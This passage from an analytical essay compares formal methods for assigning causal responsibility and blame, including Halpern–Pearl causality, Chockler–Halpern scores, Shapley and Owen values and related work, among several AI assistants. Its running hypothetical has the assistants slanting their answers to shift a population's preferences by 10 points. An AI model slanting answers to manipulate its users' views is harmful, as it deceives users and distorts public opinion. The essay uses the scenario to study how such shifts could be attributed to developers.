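The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a different definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005, and Halpern changed it again in 2015. All three versions start from a causal model, which lists the relevant variables and gives equations for how they depend on one another. Let A, B and C each equal 1 if that assistant promotes the option and 0 if it doesn't, and let T equal 1 if the population shifts by 10 points. Then:

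- Version 2: T = max(A, B, C)
- Version 3: T = min(A, B)

*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) uses structural equations of the same form for a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match could start and for a fire in wet wood that needs both. These equations work like assignments in a computer program. If T is computed from A, directly setting A to 0 may change T, but setting T does not change A.

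An actual cause has to meet three conditions:

1. The cause and the outcome both happened.
2. In some permitted contingency, changing the cause would have changed the outcome. A contingency is a situation in which the analyst holds some other variables at chosen values.
3. The cause is minimal, so it contains nothing superfluous. Otherwise, if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would count as a cause too.

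The 2001 version lets the analyst choose values that differ from what happened. In version 2, the analyst can therefore switch off B and C. The population then shifts if A promotes the option and not otherwise, so A is a cause.

If the analyst could choose contingencies freely, B would also be a cause when everyone asked A first. Halpern and Pearl prevent this with extra variables and a further requirement. Here the extra variables would record whether each assistant persuaded people. The analyst can switch off A and C so that the shift depends on B, but the shift must still occur when variables on the path from B to the shift are reset to their actual values. B persuaded nobody, so restoring that value removes the shift, and B is not a cause.

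The 2015 version is simpler because the analyst may freeze variables only at their actual values. If everyone asked A first, the analyst freezes "B persuaded people" and "C persuaded people" at "no" and removes A. The shift then disappears, so A is a cause by itself.

If everyone consulted all three assistants in the same week, freezing doesn't help, because B and C actually persuaded people. The shift disappears only if the analyst changes A, B and C together. The 2015 version therefore treats all three as one joint cause and each assistant as part of it. Halpern remarks that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes in this sense. He also proves that any part of a cause under the 2015 version is a cause under both earlier versions.

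This separates the two stories behind version 2, provided the analyst knows who asked which assistant first. Halpern accepts that A may be a cause in one model but not in a closely related one. He thinks the argument should then be about which model describes the world better.

### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a score to this definition, the degree of responsibility:

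1 / (k + 1)

where k is the fewest other changes needed before the outcome depends on this party. A party that is not a cause scores 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the six voters in the majority could have changed the result alone, so k is 0 and each scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people have to change their votes before any one vote matters, so each voter scores 1/6.

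In version 2, the shift depends on A only when B and C are both off, so k is 2 and each assistant scores 1/3. In version 3, A and B score 1 and C scores 0. If a norm needs any two of the three assistants, each scores 1/2.

When everyone asks A first, B and C score 0, but A's score is open to dispute. Freezing the fact that B and C persuaded nobody changes nothing that happened, so k is 0 and A scores 1. But the frozen situation is strange, because B and C would promote the option to people ready to accept it and still persuade none of them. If the analyst rules out such situations, B and C must both be switched off, so k is 2 and A scores 1/3. Chockler and Halpern find the same ambiguity in the rock-throwing story, where Suzy scores 1 or 1/2.

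These scores need not add up to 1, so they are not shares of the outcome. They add up to 1 in version 2 when everyone hears the same slant from all three, but to 2 in version 3 and to 11/6 in the 11–0 election. Each score also shrinks as the number of redundant causes grows. If ten assistants had each been enough to produce the same 10-point shift, each would score 1/10.

The degree of responsibility assumes that all the facts are known. Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as its average degree of responsibility over the situations it considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely it thought each one was. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one rifle holds a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

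Suppose A's developer in version 2 had thought it equally likely that both rivals would promote the option and that neither would. A's degree of responsibility would be 1/3 if both did and 1 if neither did, so the developer's degree of blame would be the average, 2/3. This is twice A's actual degree of responsibility, because the developer thought there was an even chance that A would be decisive.

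An agent can also be ignorant through its own fault. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame for a patient's death is 0 given what the doctor believed, but high given what the doctor should have known. Likewise, a developer that never tested its assistant for slant could have no blame given its actual beliefs, but a good deal given what an ordinary audit would have shown. Neither measure covers an agent's intentions or alternatives, which Chockler and Halpern consider necessary for moral judgement.

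The degree of responsibility has some support as a description of how people think. The survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) cites experiments in which the measure predicted people's judgements better than a simple counterfactual model did.

### Scoring a shift that has a size

An election is won or lost, but a preference shift has a size. To apply the definition, the analyst has to turn the shift into an event that either happened or did not, and the scores depend on how the analyst describes that event. In version 1, where A, B and C contribute 5, 3 and 2 points, their degrees of responsibility are:

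| Outcome | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shift of at least 1 or 2 points | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| At least 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| At least 4 or 5 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| At least 6 or 7 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| At least 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| At least 9 or 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the outcome is "a shift of at least 5", removing A leaves exactly 5 points from B and C, so the outcome still happens. If B is already off, removing A leaves only C's 2 points, and the outcome does not happen. A therefore needs one other change before its removal makes a difference, so it scores 1/2. B and C also score 1/2, although their contributions differ from A's. If the outcome is the full 10-point shift, every assistant is necessary and scores 1. A fourth assistant that added a tenth of a point would also score 1 for the new total.

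C contributes 2 points in every row, yet its score falls and rises as the threshold goes up. Averaging over the ten thresholds gives 0.72 for A, 0.62 for B and 0.47 for C. These averages rank the three correctly, but as percentages they come to about 40, 34 and 26 instead of 50, 30 and 20.

Chockler and Halpern were aware that size could matter. They imagine one person dumping 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch and another dumping 100. The porch can bear 999 pounds, so it collapses. They report a degree of responsibility of 1/2 for each person, but by their own definition it should be 1, since removing either load would have saved the porch. To give the larger load more responsibility, they suggest a weighted score:

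w(X) / (w(X) + w(W))

where w(X) is the weight of the party's own contribution and w(W) is the smallest total weight of other contributions that must change before the outcome depends on it.

The weighted score doesn't help in their example, because nothing else has to change and both people still score 1. It would help with a porch that could bear only 50 pounds, where either load is enough and the scores become 0.9 and 0.1. For "a shift of at least 5" in version 1, using each assistant's points as its weight gives A 0.71, B 0.38 and C 0.29. But the analyst has to know the separate contributions first, and in version 1 knowing them is already enough to apportion responsibility. In version 3 neither A nor B produces any shift alone, so it is unclear what the weights should be.

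The definition suits cases where the shift matters because it crossed a threshold, for example by deciding a referendum or establishing a norm. It works poorly for dividing a 10-percentage-point shift among the systems. Chockler and Halpern say "degree of criticality" might have been a better name, and mention that Halpern was working on an alternative based on the Shapley value.

### When one system reacts to another

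So far the assistants have acted without watching one another, but in practice a developer may change its model after seeing what a rival's model does. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) argue in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that existing definitions of actual causality go wrong when an early action changes what an agent does later. They study agents that act over several steps, each following a policy that specifies what it does given the partial information it has.

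Triantafyllou and colleagues describe an assassin who has two chances to poison a victim's water and always does so unless the water is already poisoned. The assassin poisons the water at the first chance, skips the second, and the victim dies. Undoing only the first poisoning would not save the victim, because the assassin would then poison the water at the second chance. The but-for test, applied to groups of actions, therefore makes the poisoning and the later decision not to poison a joint cause of death. To avoid this odd result, Triantafyllou and colleagues propose that an action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the altered world. In that world the assassin would have found clean water at the second chance, not poisoned water, so the later decision is part of the contingency instead.

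The 2015 Halpern–Pearl definition handles that story well but fails in another. A bodyguard can put an antidote in the water or the wine. An assassin watches, then poisons whichever drink has no antidote. The bodyguard treats the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. The definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of death because, if we hold fixed that the poison is in the wine, treating the wine would have saved the victim. But if the bodyguard had treated the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water, and the victim would still have died.

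An AI developer could be in the bodyguard's position. Suppose developer A has room to correct only one topic, rents or house prices, and B slants the other. If A corrects rents and B slants house prices, A's choice is a cause of the resulting shift under the 2015 definition, even though A could not have prevented a shift by choosing differently.

Halpern usually handles counterexamples by excluding abnormal contingencies or adding variables, though he concedes that neither is always satisfactory. Excluding abnormal contingencies doesn't work here, because if the analyst excludes the world in which the assassin poisons the drink that contains the antidote, the definition gives no cause of death, not even the poisoning.

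Triantafyllou and colleagues instead look for the smallest groups of actions that would have to change to alter the outcome, taking into account how everyone would react. Within each group, the actions that agents would still have taken under the same information are the cause, and the rest are the contingency. In the bodyguard story, only the poisoning is a cause.

Triantafyllou and colleagues also change the scoring by leaving an agent's own backup actions out of the count. In a version of Chockler and Halpern's method for agents, the assassin with two chances scores 1/2 if the policy is to use the second chance when needed, and 1 if there is no such backup plan. With the change, the assassin scores 1 either way, so a developer could not halve its responsibility by keeping a second slanted model ready in case it withdrew the first.

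To see how much these changes matter, they simulated a card game, Goofspiel, with two teams of two and asked which of one team's plays caused it not to win. Judged by the same-information rule, the 2015 definition wrongly counted at least two plays as parts of causes in most games where the team made 12 plays. Correcting such errors changed the players' degrees of responsibility, and the maximum total change ranged from 50 to 112 per cent, depending on the scoring method.

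The corrected definition still allowed more than one way to assign responsibility. One short game that ended in a draw had 19 combinations of a cause, an alternative play and a contingency. Scoring methods that took more of this detail into account shifted responsibility from one teammate to the other.

These calculations required full knowledge of the players' policies and of every chance event, and the program searched through the possible alternative plays. An analyst of real assistants would lack that knowledge and would have a larger set of alternatives to search.

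### Beckers's definition

Beckers agrees with Halpern and his coauthors that responsibility requires a causal condition and a condition about beliefs, but disagrees about what each condition should be. In one of his objections, a prisoner dies if one man loads a gun and a second fires it, or if a third man fires his own gun. The first man loads the gun, the second doesn't fire, and the third kills the prisoner. Halpern and Pearl agree that the loader did not cause the death. But suppose the third man fires only because the second did not. Halpern's 2015 definition then counts loading the gun as part of a joint cause, because the prisoner would have lived if the first man had left the gun unloaded and the second had pulled the trigger. Beckers thinks this is a mistake, since the loaded gun still played no part in the death.

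Assistants could produce the same pattern. Suppose A's slant toward an option can shift people only in combination with B's. B stays neutral, so C promotes the option hard enough to shift everyone by itself. Under the 2015 definition, A would be part of a cause of that shift even though its slant had no effect.

Beckers returns to NESS but adds a counterfactual condition. Without this condition, a man who decides not to shoot can count as a cause of a death, because his restraint leaves the victim alive for a second gunman to kill. Beckers counts an action as a cause only if there is an alternative action that would not have caused the outcome along the same causal path or part of it. The first man's alternative was to shoot, which would have caused the death along part of the same path, so his restraint is not a cause.

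The disagreement about beliefs matters more for version 2. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) measure blame by how much an agent thought its action raised the probability of the outcome. If each of two assassins is certain that the other will shoot, neither raises the probability of death, and nobody is responsible. Beckers finds this unacceptable. Under their measure, none of the three developers in version 2 would be to blame if each was sure that its rivals would promote the option anyway. Beckers's objection does not apply to Chockler and Halpern's older measure of blame, which would still give each developer 1/3.

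On Beckers's account, an agent that caused the outcome is responsible if it believed another action would have made the outcome less likely. It is also responsible if it believed another action would have left the outcome equally likely but made the agent less likely to be a cause. The probability of the outcome comes first because agents can sometimes avoid being a cause by making the outcome more likely. In one example, an assassin thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a partner will set off a bomb. Turning on a second switch makes the explosion certain but, because of the wiring, lowers the chance that the assassin's choice is a cause from 60 to 40 per cent. If agents only had to avoid being a cause, the assassin would have an excuse for turning on the second switch.

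For an agent that is responsible, Beckers's degree of responsibility is the increase in the probability of the outcome plus α times any increase in the probability of causing it, where α is the weight on the second term. In version 2, a developer that was certain its rivals would produce the shift scores α. One that thought the shift had a 60 per cent chance of happening anyway scores 0.4 + α. Beckers leaves α open, so the comparison depends on its value. With α = 0.1, the less certain developer is five times as responsible as the other, but with α = 1 it is only 1.4 times as responsible.

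### Responsibility for what a system should have known

*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) raises two objections to methods based on actual causation or the Shapley value. The first is that these methods assign more blame to agents that contribute more, which may not match people's intuitions about collaboration. The second is that they rely on real-world probabilities instead of the standard of knowledge that a responsible AI should meet.

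The complaint about contributions doesn't fit Chockler and Halpern's basic score well, since assistants that contributed 5, 3 and 2 points had the same degree of responsibility under it. Chockler and Halpern had also already allowed for what an agent should have known, in their example of the doctor. But Qi, Schölkopf and Jin build such a standard into their rule instead of leaving it to the analyst.

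One proposed rule covers an AI that decides cases it is confident about and flags the others for a human. For example, a language model might grade essays and pass the difficult ones to a teacher. If it gives a wrong grade that the teacher would have got right, the error was avoidable, and the AI and whoever designed the flagging system are responsible. If the teacher would have made the same mistake, the error was inevitable. The teacher is then responsible if the AI flagged the essay. If it did not, the AI and the designer are responsible, even though flagging the essay would not have prevented the error.

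Qi, Schölkopf and Jin justify that last judgement by saying that an AI should always consider whether asking a human might help. A similar standard for version 2 could require every developer to test its assistant for slant before release, whatever its rivals were doing. The developers of A, B and C could then all be answerable for skipping the tests, even though each assistant's but-for effect was 0. But their rule does not divide responsibility between the AI and the designer, and would not give percentages for the three developers either.

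## Dividing the total with the Shapley value and its rivals

The Shapley value gives each system a percentage of the responsibility for a preference shift. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide gains among people who can earn more together than separately. Each system's share is based on the effect it adds when it joins, averaged over all the orders in which the systems could have joined.

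Three assistants can join in six orders. In version 2, where any one is enough, whichever assistant joins first adds all 10 points and the others add nothing. Each comes first in two of the six orders, so each scores 20/6, or 3.33. In version 3, the shift appears when the later of A and B joins, so A and B score 5 each and C scores 0. In version 1 the order makes no difference, and the scores are 5, 3 and 2. The scores add up to 10 in every version. The Shapley value also works for the norm that takes hold once any two assistants promote it, where every but-for and add-first effect was 0. Whichever assistant joins second adds the 10 points, so each scores 3.33.

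With n systems, the score of system i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum is over every set S of systems that excludes i, and |S| is the number of systems in S. The n systems can join in n! (n × (n − 1) × … × 1) possible orders. The fraction is the proportion of those orders in which the members of S, and no others, join before i.

The case for this formula rests on three conditions. Efficiency requires the scores to add up to the total. Symmetry requires systems that make the same difference to every coalition to score the same. Strong monotonicity requires that a system's score never fall if its added effect on every coalition stays the same or grows. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value satisfies all three. A system that adds nothing to any coalition therefore scores 0, as C does in version 3. Anyone who objects to a Shapley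 division has to reject one of the conditions or dispute the values of v(S).

One reason to dispute them is that v(S) doesn't include when each system acted. In version 2, the Shapley value therefore gives B and C 3.33 each even if everyone asked A first, while Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility gives them 0. The Shapley value averages over orders that never happened, which is reasonable when the systems acted together but hard to defend when a log shows that everyone asked A first.

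### From group blame to individual blame

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, use the Shapley value to divide blame instead of effects. In their main example, 100 fishermen live by a lake, and the fish will die out if at least 10 of them overfish. Each fisherman expects at least 10 others to overfish anyway, so he does too, and the fish die out. Each scores close to 0 on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure of blame, as do developers in version 2 who are sure that their rivals will promote the option. Nobody can fault the fishermen's beliefs either, since they turned out to be true.

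Friedenberg and Halpern's solution is to score the group first. They ask how far its members could have reduced the probability of the outcome by coordinating, and discount the answer by what coordination would have cost:

group blame = δ · (W − c) / W

Here δ is the reduction in probability, c is the extra cost, and W sets how heavily cost counts. The group's blame is the highest score among the feasible ways of coordinating. The group would have little blame if no two fishermen spoke the same language, because c would be close to W, but a lot if they could easily have agreed to fine anyone who overfished. Scoring every smaller group in the same way produces a table like v(S), which the Shapley value uses to divide the whole group's blame among its members.

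In another example, seven committee members vote on a bill that needs four votes, and it fails because five vote no. One of the five had thought that each of the other six members was 60 per cent likely to vote yes, and that each member who applied social pressure would add 5 percentage points to everyone's chance of voting yes, at a cost of 100. If all seven had applied pressure, the bill's chance of passing would have risen by 0.453 at a total cost of 700. The published group blame is 0.390, which is what the formula gives if W is 5,000. Her share is 0.073, given that changing her vote would have cost her another 2,000. For a member with the same beliefs who could have changed her vote for 500, the share is 0.120.

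A member's blame can rise while the group's falls. For a no-voter who thought that social pressure would add only 3 points per person, group blame is 0.317 instead of 0.390, but her own share is 0.079 instead of 0.073. Her share rises because her own vote matters more when the group can do less.

Because these scores use each member's own beliefs, the shares of members with different beliefs do not add up to a single total. To apportion blame among three developers, someone has to choose one set of beliefs for all of them, such as what a reasonable developer would have believed. Suppose that, on those beliefs, the three could certainly have prevented the shift in version 2 by agreeing to stay neutral, at a cost of a fifth of W. Suppose also that no smaller group could have done anything to prevent it. The group's blame is then 0.8 and each developer's is 0.27. If competition law had made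 such an agreement impossible, each developer's blame would be 0 again.

### Blaming an agent more for behaving better

*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) tests the Shapley value against four alternatives. It studies agents that work towards a shared goal over several steps, and divides the gap between their policies' average performance and the best possible performance. For each set of agents S, Δ_S is the improvement if the members of S had acted as well as possible while everyone else behaved as before. In the running example, acting well can mean not promoting the option, in which case Δ_S is the number of points that removing S would have prevented, v(N) − v(N without S). The Shapley value is the same whether it is calculated from v or Δ.

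The simplest alternative, marginal contribution, assigns each agent the Δ for that agent alone, which in the running example is its but-for effect. The Banzhaf index, which the lawyer John Banzhaf developed in the 1960s to measure voting power, averages an agent's added effect over all the sets it could join rather than over all the orders. Max-efficient rationality assigns as much blame as possible without blaming any group for more than it could have prevented. Average participation, which Triantafyllou and colleagues invented, splits the Δ_S of each non-empty set equally among the members that make a difference to at least one coalition, then averages the results over all these sets.

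Applied to the three assistants and to the norm that needs any two of them, these methods give the following scores for A, B and C:

| Method | Version 1: separate audiences | Version 2: any one is enough | Version 3: A and B both required | Any two are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 5, 3, 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 10, 10, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Shapley value | 5, 3, 2 | 3.33 each | 5, 5, 0 | 3.33 each |
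| Banzhaf index | 5, 3, 2 | 2.5 each | 5, 5, 0 | 5 each |
| Max-efficient rationality | 5, 3, 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 10 in any split between A and B | 0, 0, 0 |
| Average participation | 2.26, 1.83, 1.62 | 0.48 each | 4.29, 4.29, 0 | 1.90 each |

Triantafyllou and colleagues call a method "valid" if it never assigns more blame than there is to divide. The Banzhaf index fails this test when any two of the three assistants are enough to produce the 10-point shift. Each assistant makes the difference in two of the four sets it could join, so each is assigned half the shift, for a total of 15 points. Max-efficient rationality is always valid, but it assigns no blame in two of the four columns. In version 3 it also doesn't determine how to divide the blame between A and B, so the analyst needs a further rule.

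The Shapley value is always valid and efficient, but it lacks a property that Triantafyllou and colleagues call performance monotonicity. Under this property, an agent never gets more blame for switching to a policy that improves the outcome while everyone else's policy stays the same. For example, suppose there are only two assistants, A and B. A can slant its answers or stay neutral, and B can say nothing or attach a blanket correction to everything. The table shows how far the population's preferences move, in either direction, from where they would otherwise have been.

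| | B says nothing | B attaches corrections |
|---|---|---|
| A slants its answers | 10 | 8 |
| A stays neutral | 0 | 6 |

If A slants its answers and B says nothing, the shift to be divided is 10 points. B could have prevented 2 of them by itself, and A could have prevented all 10. B therefore adds 2 if it comes first in the order and 0 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, 1. If B attaches corrections, the shift falls to 8. B can't do any better while A slants its answers, so it adds 0 if it comes first. But A could have prevented only 2 of the 8 points by staying neutral, because B's corrections would then have misled people, so B adds the other 6 if it comes second. Its Shapley value is now 3, so its blame has tripled even though it made the outcome better.

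This happens because the Shapley value also depends on how B's behaviour would have worked alongside an ideal A. A policy that compensates for a bad partner can look poor when paired with an ideal one. Under marginal contribution, which leaves A's behaviour unchanged, B's blame falls from 2 to 0 when B starts attaching corrections.

Triantafyllou and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation where two agents controlled a single figure crossing a grid with hazards. One agent steered and sometimes misjudged the hazards. The other could override the first, incurring a penalty, and used a model of the first agent's behavior to decide when. The pair did best when this model was accurate, so a performance-monotonic method should have assigned the overriding agent the least blame then. Marginal contribution and average participation did so, but the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index did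 not.

Another formula wouldn't solve the problem. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can be efficient, symmetric and performance-monotonic while giving 0 to agents that contribute nothing. Average participation relaxes two of these requirements. Its guarantee that better performance never increases an agent's blame holds only as long as the same agents remain able to make a difference, and it assigns the average of Δ_S over all sets instead of the full total. In version 2, this average is only 1.43 of the 10 points.

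A second simulation shows how quickly this loss grows. Four agents each chose between two levels at every step, and the group earned a reward if at least m of them chose the lower level. All four always chose the upper level. When m was 1, any agent could have earned the group its reward alone, so marginal contribution assigned each agent the full blame, which added up to four times the total. When m was 2, marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assigned no blame, while the Banzhaf index assigned too much (1.5 times the total, by its formula). Average participation was always valid, but by its formula it assigns the whole total when m is 1 and only a fifteenth of it when m is 4. The Shapley value assigned exactly the total every time.

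All of this assumes that the analyst knows each agent's policy. For cases where the policies are only estimates, Triantafyllou and colleagues propose that an agent should never receive more blame because of the analyst's uncertainty than it would if the facts were known. They call this condition Blackstone consistency, after the jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The analyst can meet it by giving each agent the lowest score consistent with the evidence. Suppose that in version 1 the contributions of 5, 3 and 2 could each be wrong by a point. A, B and C would then be assigned 4, 2 and 1, leaving 3 of the 10 points unassigned.

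In the simulations, calculating Shapley values from the single best estimate typically over-blamed agents, and more so as uncertainty grew. The Blackstone-consistent version never over-blamed anyone but assigned less total blame as uncertainty grew. Average participation stayed closest to the scores it would have given with full information. Marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assigned no blame even when the possible errors were small. Triantafyllou and colleagues conclude that no method is best for every purpose. Efficiency is essential for shares that must add up to 100 per cent, but requiring it means that a developer may sometimes be assigned a larger share for doing better.

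### What the systems outside the coalition are doing

To calculate v({A}), the analyst has to decide what B and C do while A acts. In the running example, they do nothing. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) instead assumes that every agent outside the coalition does whatever makes the outcome least likely.

In their example, two autonomous cars approach a junction in the snow. If neither brakes, they crash. If they do brake, car 1 has a 0.2 chance of failing to stop and car 2 has a 0.6 chance. Suppose neither brakes. The probability of a crash is then 1 with both cars in the coalition. With only car 1 in it, car 2 brakes, and the probability is 0.6. With only car 2 in it, car 1 brakes, and the probability is 0.2. With neither in it, both brake, and the probability is 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.12. The Shapley value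 of car 1 is therefore

½ (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ (1 − 0.2) = 0.64

and that of car 2 is 0.24. They add up to 0.88, because nobody is responsible for the 0.12 chance of a crash that braking could not have removed. Car 1 bears more responsibility because its brakes were more likely to work.

Applied to assistants, this rule would assign more responsibility to developers whose systems can correct others. Suppose only A and B exist, each slants its answers, and either slant alone is enough to cause the 10-point shift. B could also have corrected A's slant with an even chance of success, while A could not have corrected B's. With A alone in the coalition, B tries to correct it, so the expected shift is 5 points. With B alone, the shift is 10. A's share is therefore 2.5 points and B's is 7.5, although the two behaved identically. If systems outside the coalition were simply inactive, each share would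 be 5. Assigning B more responsibility makes sense if the question is who could have prevented the shift, but it also gives developers a reason not to build systems that can correct their rivals. Mu and Najib don't claim to have given a definitive account of responsibility.

### Filling in the table for a real population

Three systems have 8 coalitions, ten have 1,024, and twenty have more than a million. The main obstacle is that nearly all of these coalitions describe countries that never existed. The arithmetic is a smaller obstacle, because a computer can approximate the Shapley value by randomly sampling the orders in which systems join.

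Even perfect removal experiments would not be enough to determine the Shapley value. Suppose researchers could switch off A, B and C one at a time across the whole country, and found each time that the 10-point shift remained. They would then know how much shift every pair produces, but not how much any assistant would produce alone. The same results would therefore fit different Shapley values for A. If A alone would have produced 10 points while B and C alone would each have produced nothing, A's Shapley value is 6.67. If B and C could each have produced the shift alone and A could not, A's Shapley value is 0.

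Each entry in the table also depends on the choice of baseline. Take the variant of version 1 where B learned one of its 3 points from A's text. If the baseline is switching A off today, the Shapley values are 5, 3 and 2. If the baseline is a history in which A never existed, that point requires both A and B, so they split it and score 5.5 and 2.5. The Shapley value still counts the point only once, whereas the but-for effects counted it twice. It also gives usable amounts when two editors with opposing slants cancel each other out, with +0.05 for one and −0.05 for the other.

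### Who counts as a player

Game theorists call the parties that share the total "players". The analyst has to choose the players before calculating the scores, and this choice can affect the scores more than the systems' behavior does. Suppose that in version 3, A and B both picked up their slant from one group of campaigners, and that nothing would have happened without the campaigners' posts. If the analyst treats the campaigners as part of the background, A and B score 5 each. If the analyst counts them as a player, all three parties are necessary and each scores 3.33.

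Adding users changes the scores still more, since no assistant can shift the preferences of people who won't listen to it. If users count as a single player in version 1, they split each assistant's contribution equally with that assistant, so the users score 5 and the assistants score 2.5, 1.5 and 1. In version 2 the users score 7.5 and each assistant only 0.83, because the users are necessary and each assistant is replaceable. These scores may describe the causal structure fairly, but they are an odd division of responsibility because they assign three quarters of the shift to the people whose preferences the assistants changed. The formula doesn't determine whether to exclude users, which is a judgement about who should have to answer for the shift.

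Splitting one system into parts, as with Grok and its written guideline, also changes the result. If A's slant in version 3 needs both a model and a guideline, and the analyst counts them as separate players, the model, the guideline and B score 3.33 each. The total for A's developer rises from 5 to 6.67, although it has done nothing differently.

Companies could exploit this. In version 2, suppose A's developer offers the same assistant under two brand names, and each brand would have been enough to produce the shift. There are now four players with 2.5 points each, so A's total rises from 3.33 to 5, and its developer would prefer to count as one player. In version 3, the incentive reverses if either of A's brands can do A's part. B is now harder to replace than either brand, so B scores 6.67 and A's two brands score 1.67 each. The duplicate cuts the developer's share from 5 to 3.33 and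 increases B's.

In 1977, the game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed a version of the Shapley value in which splitting a product into brands doesn't change a firm's total. The analyst groups the products by firm and counts only the orders in which each firm's products join consecutively. In version 2, A's firm comes first in a third of these orders, so it scores 3.33 in total, or 1.67 for each brand. In version 3, A's firm and B's firm score 5 each.

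Someone still has to decide which systems to group together before calculating the Owen value. Suppose that in version 2, B is an app that a separate company runs on A's model. Grouping by company gives A, B and C 3.33 each. Grouping by underlying model puts A and B together, so they score 2.5 each and C scores 5. A regulator could defend either grouping, since one company chose to release the app and the other trained the model whose slant the app passes on.

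### Online advertising as a working case

Advertisers already divide credit for influencing the same people among several channels. Someone may see a display ad, get an email, click on a search ad and then buy a pair of shoes, and the advertiser wants to know how much credit each channel deserves. Zhao, Mahboobi and Bagheri (2018), in *Shapley Value Methods for Attribution Modeling in Online Advertising*, treat the channels as players, use the Shapley value to measure what each contributes to a campaign's results, and give a simpler formula for calculating that value.

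Advertising is an easier case than preference change because purchases can be counted and companies log who saw which ads. Different people see different combinations of ads, so the logs seem to contain many of the rows of the v(S) table that are missing for a country. Even so, *Causally Motivated Attribution* (2016) reported that the industry had no generally accepted framework for measuring attribution. *Shapley Meets Uniform* later pointed out that most of the rules of thumb in use had no formal justification and illustrated how the most common ones can fail. One such rule is uniform attribution, which divides the credit equally.

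A basic difficulty is that some people would have bought the shoes anyway. Suppose that 10 in every 100 people who saw both a search ad and a display ad made a purchase, and that 6 would have done so without any ads. A method that divides all 10 purchases between the ads gives them two and a half times the credit they deserve. INSEAD, the business school, likewise argues in an article on attribution that methods should account for what would have been expected without the ad. It adds that current methods do not answer the central question of how much a particular ad influences the decision to buy.

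*Shapley Meets Uniform* proposes a "counterfactual adjusted" Shapley value to overcome the ordinary version's shortcomings in advertising. It models a customer as moving through stages on the way to a purchase, where each ad's effect depends on the stage. In that model, the new measure reduces to a corrected form of uniform attribution, which makes it practical to calculate. The correction still relies on the model describing customer behavior well.

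A researcher could fill in the table for assistants in the same way, by comparing the preferences of people who use only A, both A and B, or none, but this has two problems. The first is selection, which advertisers also face. A search ad reaches people who were already looking for the product, and people may choose an assistant because they already share its slant. The second, interference, is a bigger problem for assistants. The entry v({A}) describes a country in which only A exists, but people who use only A still live among people who use B and C. Advertisers can often ignore interference because showing one person shoe ads has little effect on what the neighbours buy. With collective preferences, an assistant's effect on its users' neighbours may account for most of the shift.

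### Does responsibility add up to a fixed total?

Efficiency is the condition that lets Shapley scores be used as percentages, and some philosophers reject it for responsibility. In 1985 Michael Zimmerman denied that there is a fixed amount of responsibility and that each person's share must therefore shrink as more people become involved. The belief in a fixed amount is now called the "pie fallacy".

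Suppose A is the only assistant in one country and shifts the population's preferences by 10 points. In a neighbouring country, A does the same thing, but B and C do it too, at the same time, and any one of them would have been enough to cause the 10-point shift. A's Shapley value is 10 in the first country and 3.33 in the second. Critics of treating responsibility as a fixed total to be divided would say that A is equally responsible in both, because its conduct and its connection to the outcome are the same. They would also hold B and C fully responsible, and accept a total of 300 per cent.

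In version 3, by contrast, this view makes A and B each only partly responsible, because each contributed only part of what was needed. The Shapley value ranks the two cases the other way round, giving A 3.33 in version 2 and 5 in version 3. Chockler and Halpern's score does the same, giving A 1/3 in version 2 and 1 in version 3. The critics' view also makes the choice of players less important. If B's part in version 3 had come from a rise in interest rates instead of an assistant, A's responsibility would be the same on their view, whereas its Shapley value would be 5 if the interest rate counted as a player and 10 if it was part of the background.

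Another objection is that some responsibility may not be divisible at all. Friedenberg and Halpern discuss how the philosopher David Cooper, in 1968, compared it to the flavour of a stew, which comes from how the ingredients combine, so nobody can say how much is due to the carrots. They suggest that Cooper would reject the efficiency condition. Version 3 is somewhat like the stew. The Shapley value splits the shift equally between A and B because they are interchangeable in the table, not because anyone has traced 5 points to each.

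The usual reply is that payments have to add up to the loss even if degrees of responsibility don't add up to 100%. If the shift cost some industry £30 million, and A, B and C are each fully responsible, the industry should still receive £30 million, not £90 million. Someone therefore has to divide the bill, either by formula or by asking a jury for percentages. Kaiserman (2017) argues in *Partial Liability* that a defendant should be liable for a loss only to the degree that their wrongdoing contributed to causing it. In version 3, this principle suggests that each developer should pay a share. In version 2, if each slant fully caused the shift, the industry could claim the whole amount from any one developer under this principle, and a further rule would have to divide the cost among the three.

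Some legal systems already separate these two steps. Under joint and several liability, as Friedenberg and Halpern explain, the injured party can recover the full amount from any one defendant, who may then try to recover part of it from the others. They think degrees of blame will probably matter in that second step. They also cite Ferey and Dehez (2016), who applied the Shapley value to cases where the damage each party does depends on what earlier parties did, and found that the results fitted some existing case law well.

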